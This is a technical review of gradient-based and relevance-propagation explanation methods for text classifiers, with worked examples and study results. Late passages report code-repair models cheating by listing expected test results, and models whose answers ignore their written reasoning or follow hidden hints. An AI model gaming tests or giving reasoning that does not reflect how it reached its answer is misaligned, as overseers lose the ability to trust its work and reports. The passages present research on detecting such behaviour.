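This failure differs from the one in the LSTM, where SA ranked "a" and "of" lowest and mainly erred by mixing strong words of both sentiments. In the newer models, gradient scores can miss the sentiment words altogether.

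### When the same gradient scores succeed

Llama 3.1's gradient explanations won only 46.0% of the time on SST-2, but 97.2% on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The e-SNLI rate was the highest for any model and method in the English tests, and 12 percentage points above attention on the same task. On the long reviews in IMDB, gradient explanations won 91.4% of the time for Qwen but only 42.6% for GPT-2. We can therefore infer little about how well gradient explanations will do on one task from their results on another, even for the same model.

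Some of the poor results may be due to the classifier rather than the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompts with GPT-2, and its accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 52% to 74%, where guessing would give about 50%. On e-SNLI, which has three classes, its accuracy was 31% to 34%, about the same as guessing.

The gradient's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, it was 14.7% with the standard prompt and 68.6% with another, although accuracy was almost the same. On SST-2, a minimal prompt put the gradient (55.2%) ahead of attention (43.4%), reversing the usual order.

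The treatment of the tokens outside the top 20% also affected the results. Basu and Chakraborty tried both deleting them and replacing them with tokens from other texts, which kept the input the same length. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, replacement lowered attention's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6% but left the gradient's almost unchanged, at 83.4%. For Llama 3.1, the gradient's win rate was still 90.1%. The gradient's success on e-SNLI therefore doesn't depend on deletion. Neither do its worst failures, since its win rate on the four example sentences was 0% with both treatments.

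The study also included BERT, and the result again depended on the dataset. Among four methods, the gradient preserved the least confidence on SST-2 and the most on IMDB.

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared three models' highlighted tokens with human annotations and found that the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (absolute value below 0.04). The evidence against choosing "a" over "gorgeous" is that the model's confidence was better preserved with random words, not that the choice looks absurd.

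The study finds that gradient explanations can do worse than chance on short reviews. It compares them with attention but not with LRP, AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit, so it does not show whether these decomposition methods would do better on the same sentences. *A Close Look* includes these methods but tests only grammar. Neither study uses a recent language model to repeat the original comparison of SA and LRP on the sentiment of film reviews.

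### Duplicate information and closed models

Holding attention weights constant may also help with a form of saturation. *GIM* (2025) describes "attention self-repair", in which the softmax compensates when one of several similar tokens loses its weight. Suppose two tokens each have a value of 1 and an attention weight of 0.45, and a third has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.10. The output is 0.90. If we block attention to the first token, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and the output falls only to 0.82. Blocking attention to both similar tokens would reduce it to 0.

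The derivative of the output with respect to the first token's matching score is also small, at 0.045. Methods that measure the effect of changing this score, either by taking a derivative or by removing the token from attention, will therefore underestimate the token's importance. LRP with constant weights would give each of the two similar tokens 0.45. *GIM* proposes a correction and reports significantly better faithfulness than existing methods on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

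AttnLRP takes no more passes through the network than a plain gradient, and the implementation in *A Close Look* ran it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as earlier software.

All these methods need access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply them to a model that a company offers only through a chat service. They can still change the input and observe the answer. In a preliminary experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed some of the steps from the written reasoning of three such models and asked for a new answer. One model classified 97% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, but its answers hardly depended on the steps it had written.

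## When does sensitivity analysis do as well as its rivals, or better?

Gradient scores have done well in some tests on transformers. Examples are the results with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI and the tie for first place at finding subjects with BERT-base. Two broader comparisons of explanation methods for text also favoured gradients. But "gradient" can refer to several formulas, and some rank words differently from sensitivity analysis (SA).

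### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made sure they knew which words a classifier relied on by planting them. They used three datasets: the short SST-2 movie reviews, the longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each by 20% with copies of ordinary texts into which they had inserted invented tokens, and they let those tokens decide the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

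- One token decides the label.
- One token decides the label, but only if a second token is also present.
- The order of two tokens decides the label.

BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens. An explanation method's precision is the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token, or the top two if the shortcut has two tokens.

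The table compares Gradient×Input with the L2 norm of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as SA.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT: gradient norm | BERT: Gradient×Input | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, one token | 99% | 29% | 95% | 100% |
| SST-2, token in context | 99% | 58% | 50% | 76% |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 100% | 31% | 51% | 92% |
| IMDB, one token | 99% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
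| IMDB, token in context | 87% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 96% | 50% | 52% | 81% |
| Toxicity, one token | 99% | 41% | 37% | 100% |
| Toxicity, token in context | 99% | 43% | 54% | 68% |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 100% | 47% | 56% | 88% |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token. LIME with its best settings scored from 59% to 100%, and Integrated Gradients with a mask token as the reference scored from 47% to 99%. On the LSTM, Gradient×Input beat the gradient norm in seven of the nine cases. The norm's precision of about 50% on two-token shortcuts suggests that it usually found only one of the two tokens.

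The L1 and L2 norms gave the same results on BERT, but averaging the derivatives with their signs instead cut precision to between 34% and 46%. The toy example showed that a signed sum like this is arbitrary.

The results come from a single training run of each model, and the study did not include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The test also suits SA, because a method only has to find the tokens with a strong effect, not show which class they support.

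### Why Gradient×Input can miss a planted token

Gradient×Input adds up the products of derivatives and input values, so positive and negative products can cancel, which can't happen in the gradient norm. As the list 1, 2, 6 showed, normalisation makes the products add up to zero, or nearly so. When a network normalises each word's embedding separately, that sum is the word's own Gradient×Input score, so the score is close to zero however much the word matters.

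For example, suppose a word's embedding is (3, 4) and the score is 10 times the first number divided by the embedding's length, which is 5. The score is then 6, and its derivatives are 1.28 and −0.96. SA gives the word a relevance of 1.28² + 0.96² = 2.56, while Gradient×Input gives it 3 × 1.28 − 4 × 0.96 = 0. If another word had the same embedding but the network multiplied by 1 instead of 10, SA would give that word a hundredth of the relevance, while Gradient×Input would again give zero.

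BERT normalises its embeddings before the first attention layer and the LSTM has no such step, which fits the results. The cancellation in BERT is not exact, because the network adds information about each word's position before normalising. Bastings and colleagues explain the difference between the models another way, suggesting that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

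A signed ranking can also put a planted token at the bottom, because when two tokens decide the label together, one of them may get a negative score. For the LSTM, a reader would have to go through the top 212 words of an IMDB review on average to find both tokens of the in-context shortcut with Gradient×Input, compared with 161 with a random ranking and 22 with the gradient norm.

### Five properties, and the variant that won

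Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, concluded that gradient-based methods were the best overall. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on e-SNLI, movie reviews and tweets, with five copies of each model. They then scored nine explanation methods on five properties:

- agreement with the words that people had marked
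- how well the explanation predicts the model's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by masking words in order of relevance
- whether copies of a model that process a text similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations

The L2 norm of the gradient had the best average score across the five properties in two of the nine combinations of model and dataset. LIME was also best in two, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, was best in one. InputXGradient with L2 aggregation was best in the other four. Like Gradient×Input, it multiplies each derivative by its input value, but it then takes the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them up.

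In the toy classifier without gates, Gradient×Input gave "thrilling" 2.0 and "mess" −2.2. The L2 norms of the same products are 1.81 and 1.71. The winning variant uses these norms, so it includes the word's value but drops the sign. Without the sign, it would still not distinguish praise from criticism.

The averages also include agreement with people, which measures plausibility, so the next table gives only the faithfulness results for BERT. The researchers masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation.

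| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Derivative × value, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Derivative × value, averaged | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

Averaging the products ranks words in the same order as adding them, so the fourth row corresponds to Gradient×Input. Gradient×Input did no better than random masking on two datasets and worse on the third. The gradient norm did much better than random masking on e-SNLI and the tweets, but no better on the movie reviews.

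Occlusion's results are puzzling because it came first in the 2019 deletion test, almost by design, yet here it was close to random on e-SNLI and far worse on the reviews. Part of the difference may come from how much text each test removes, since the 2019 test removed at most three words. Until someone explains the gap, the table is better evidence that gradient norms find influential words than that occlusion doesn't. Atanasova and colleagues did not test LRP either, so neither study compares SA with the method that beat it on the LSTM movie reviews.

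### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the heatmap changed. They randomized the whole network at once, each layer separately, and the layers cumulatively, starting from the output.

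Plain gradients change when a network's weights are randomized, because the derivatives depend on the weights of every layer. Guided backpropagation failed this test on images, because its heatmap stayed the same when the last layer was random.

Multiplying by the input can also make the heatmap resemble the input image. A black pixel has the value zero, so Gradient×Input gives it zero relevance whatever the weights are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a handwritten 3 whose outline remained visible in the Gradient×Input heatmap of a network trained on randomised data. In another example, the LRP heatmap still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of a network had been randomised. Word embeddings contain few exact zeros, so this effect is probably weaker in text.

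Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method's output could depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong words, as SA's does with "a thrilling mess".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the results of sanity checks. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so the paper concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer one over the other. It still agrees that a method for explaining a model must depend on that model.

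### Rules that lose track of the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain mathematically why some backward rules ignore the last layers. They start with the LRP rule where α = 1 and β = 0, which passes relevance only to positive contributions. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative shares.

Suppose that each layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. Now compare two explanations, one that starts with all the relevance on the first neuron and one that starts with all of it on the second:

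| Layers passed | Start on first neuron | Start on second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, so after ten layers it is less than 0.00001. If the two starting points stand for two classes, both classes get practically the same heatmap. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for any long product of such tables under mild conditions. On a 16-layer image network, the rule's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

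Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance to one neuron below and −50% to the other, relevance would still be conserved, but the difference between the two explanations would double at every layer. The theorem therefore does not cover LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which has some negative shares. But the heatmaps from that rule also converged in the experiments. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but gave noisy heatmaps.

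This result does not affect the basic LRP rule, because that rule matches Gradient×Input in ReLU networks, and Sixt and colleagues point out that gradients do not converge in this way. The ε-rule, which Arras and colleagues used on text, is the basic rule with a small stabiliser and also allows negative shares, so the result gives no reason to doubt the LRP scores for the movie reviews.

The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave the smoothest explanations when the input changed slightly, but that advantage is doubtful. Its heatmaps barely depend on the last layers, so they may be smooth partly because they miss what those layers do.

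*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that such heatmaps represent the information the network uses from the input, not a score for each part of the input. It also notes that these methods have detected misleading correlations. Under this interpretation, the heatmaps can be useful, but they should not be read as showing the evidence for one class over another.

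### What scores that add up cannot show

A more general argument in favour of gradients comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

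Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, have both properties. People often use such scores to predict what the model would do if an input changed a little, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

Two models with one input show why scores that satisfy completeness can fail to predict the effect of a small change. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls as f(x) = 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, as their gradients of 1 and −1 show.

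The general theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. One can then always adjust a model far from the input to give its score any desired value, without changing the model near the input.

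Suppose that someone uses only the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The theorem says that, in the worst case,

P(correct if rising) + P(correct if falling) ≤ 1

Guessing by coin toss gives a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided that the changes to the input are small enough. The proof gives no guarantee for larger changes.

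### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. They used the simple models f(x) = ax^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline. Between 25% and 50% of the time, the score has the wrong sign for predicting a small change.

They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at identifying inputs the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method, including gradients, was close to random. Gradients can therefore lose their theoretical advantage when the changes are no longer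 tiny.

Another reply is that the scores are correct answers to a different question. In models A and B, going from the baseline to the input does raise the output by 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* blames failures of this kind on using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. On that view, the theorem is a warning about how people use the scores, not a proof that the scores are wrong.

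The theorem also applies less well to words. Someone who asks what "thrilling" contributed usually wants to compare the sentence with and without the word, and those are two separate cases, not a continuous range. The theorem's definitions do not directly fit LRP either, because LRP has no explicit baseline, biases absorb some of the relevance, and the scores depend on how the network computes the output. Even so, LRP's scores do not show the effect of small changes.

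Some impossibility results also apply to gradients. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rank those features differently.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model many times on changed inputs. For a movie review, this means replacing or removing the word being tested, as in the earlier check of "thrilling".

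### Questions that local sensitivity answers

SA is a natural choice when the question really is about small changes. One example is the search for a slight disturbance that alters the output. If every number in an embedding may change by at most ε, the best step to first order is

change in x_d = ε × sign(∂f/∂x_d)

With derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1 and ε = 0.01, the step is (0.01, −0.01), and the score rises by about 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004. This is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, so the norm measures how vulnerable the score is to the most effective such disturbance. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use a step of this kind to disturb a language model's internal representation of the prompt, and train the model to withstand it.

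Jia and colleagues also use gradients to measure how far a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A model may write plausible steps but take its answer directly from the prompt, for example from a misleading hint. They compute the derivative of the loss for the answer with respect to each token's embedding, and take its L2 norm, g. They then calculate two shares:

prompt share = sum of g over the prompt / sum of g over all tokens

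reasoning share = sum of g over the reasoning / sum of g over all tokens

If the norms add up to 3 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer, the prompt's share is 30% and the reasoning's share is 60%. A high prompt share is a sign that the answer bypasses the reasoning.

The missing sign does no harm here, because a hint matters whether it makes the answer more or less likely. When a model is almost certain of a choice between two answers, all the derivatives of the loss shrink by the same factor, and using shares cancels that factor.

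To test the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient shares were also consistent with Qwen's answers depending more on the reasoning than DeepSeek's. A rival measure, the change in the answer's probabilities when the model's access to its reasoning is blocked, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

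Ordering two models correctly is weak evidence, since chance alone would do so half the time. A training experiment adds some support. In it, models learned to repair code but often cheated by listing the expected test results. Three of four changes to the training method made the models reveal this strategy in their reasoning much more often, and the same three lowered the prompt share.

These still measure the effect of small changes to embeddings, so they can't show the effect of deleting the hint. If the network is saturated, they could also miss the influence of a token that matters.

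### Using SA as a fair baseline

Many comparisons leave out details that decide how well SA performs. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which other researchers looked for planted tokens in movie reviews and reported an accuracy of only 12% to 13% for gradient methods. They had averaged the signed derivatives, and Bastings and colleagues blame the poor result on this choice. A fair comparison needs a few precautions:

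- State the formula, including how it pools the derivatives of a word's embedding. An average of signed derivatives is not a version of SA.
- State the target: whether the derivative is of the score, the probability, the loss or a difference between two scores, and whether the class is the true one or the predicted one.
- Include random rankings. Basu and Chakraborty compared verdicts based on raw deletion scores with verdicts based on random choices of the same size, in 120 tests of written reasoning. The verdicts disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. Deleting almost anything lowers a model's confidence, so a large drop proves little by itself.
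- Include a signed method, such as Gradient×Input or LRP. On transformers, Gradient×Input alone is too weak a rival.
- Test SA only on what an unsigned score can show. It can compete at finding influential words, but not at finding words that oppose a class.
- Treat signed methods equally fairly. If the task is to find influential words whatever their direction, rank the words by the absolute values of the signed scores as well.
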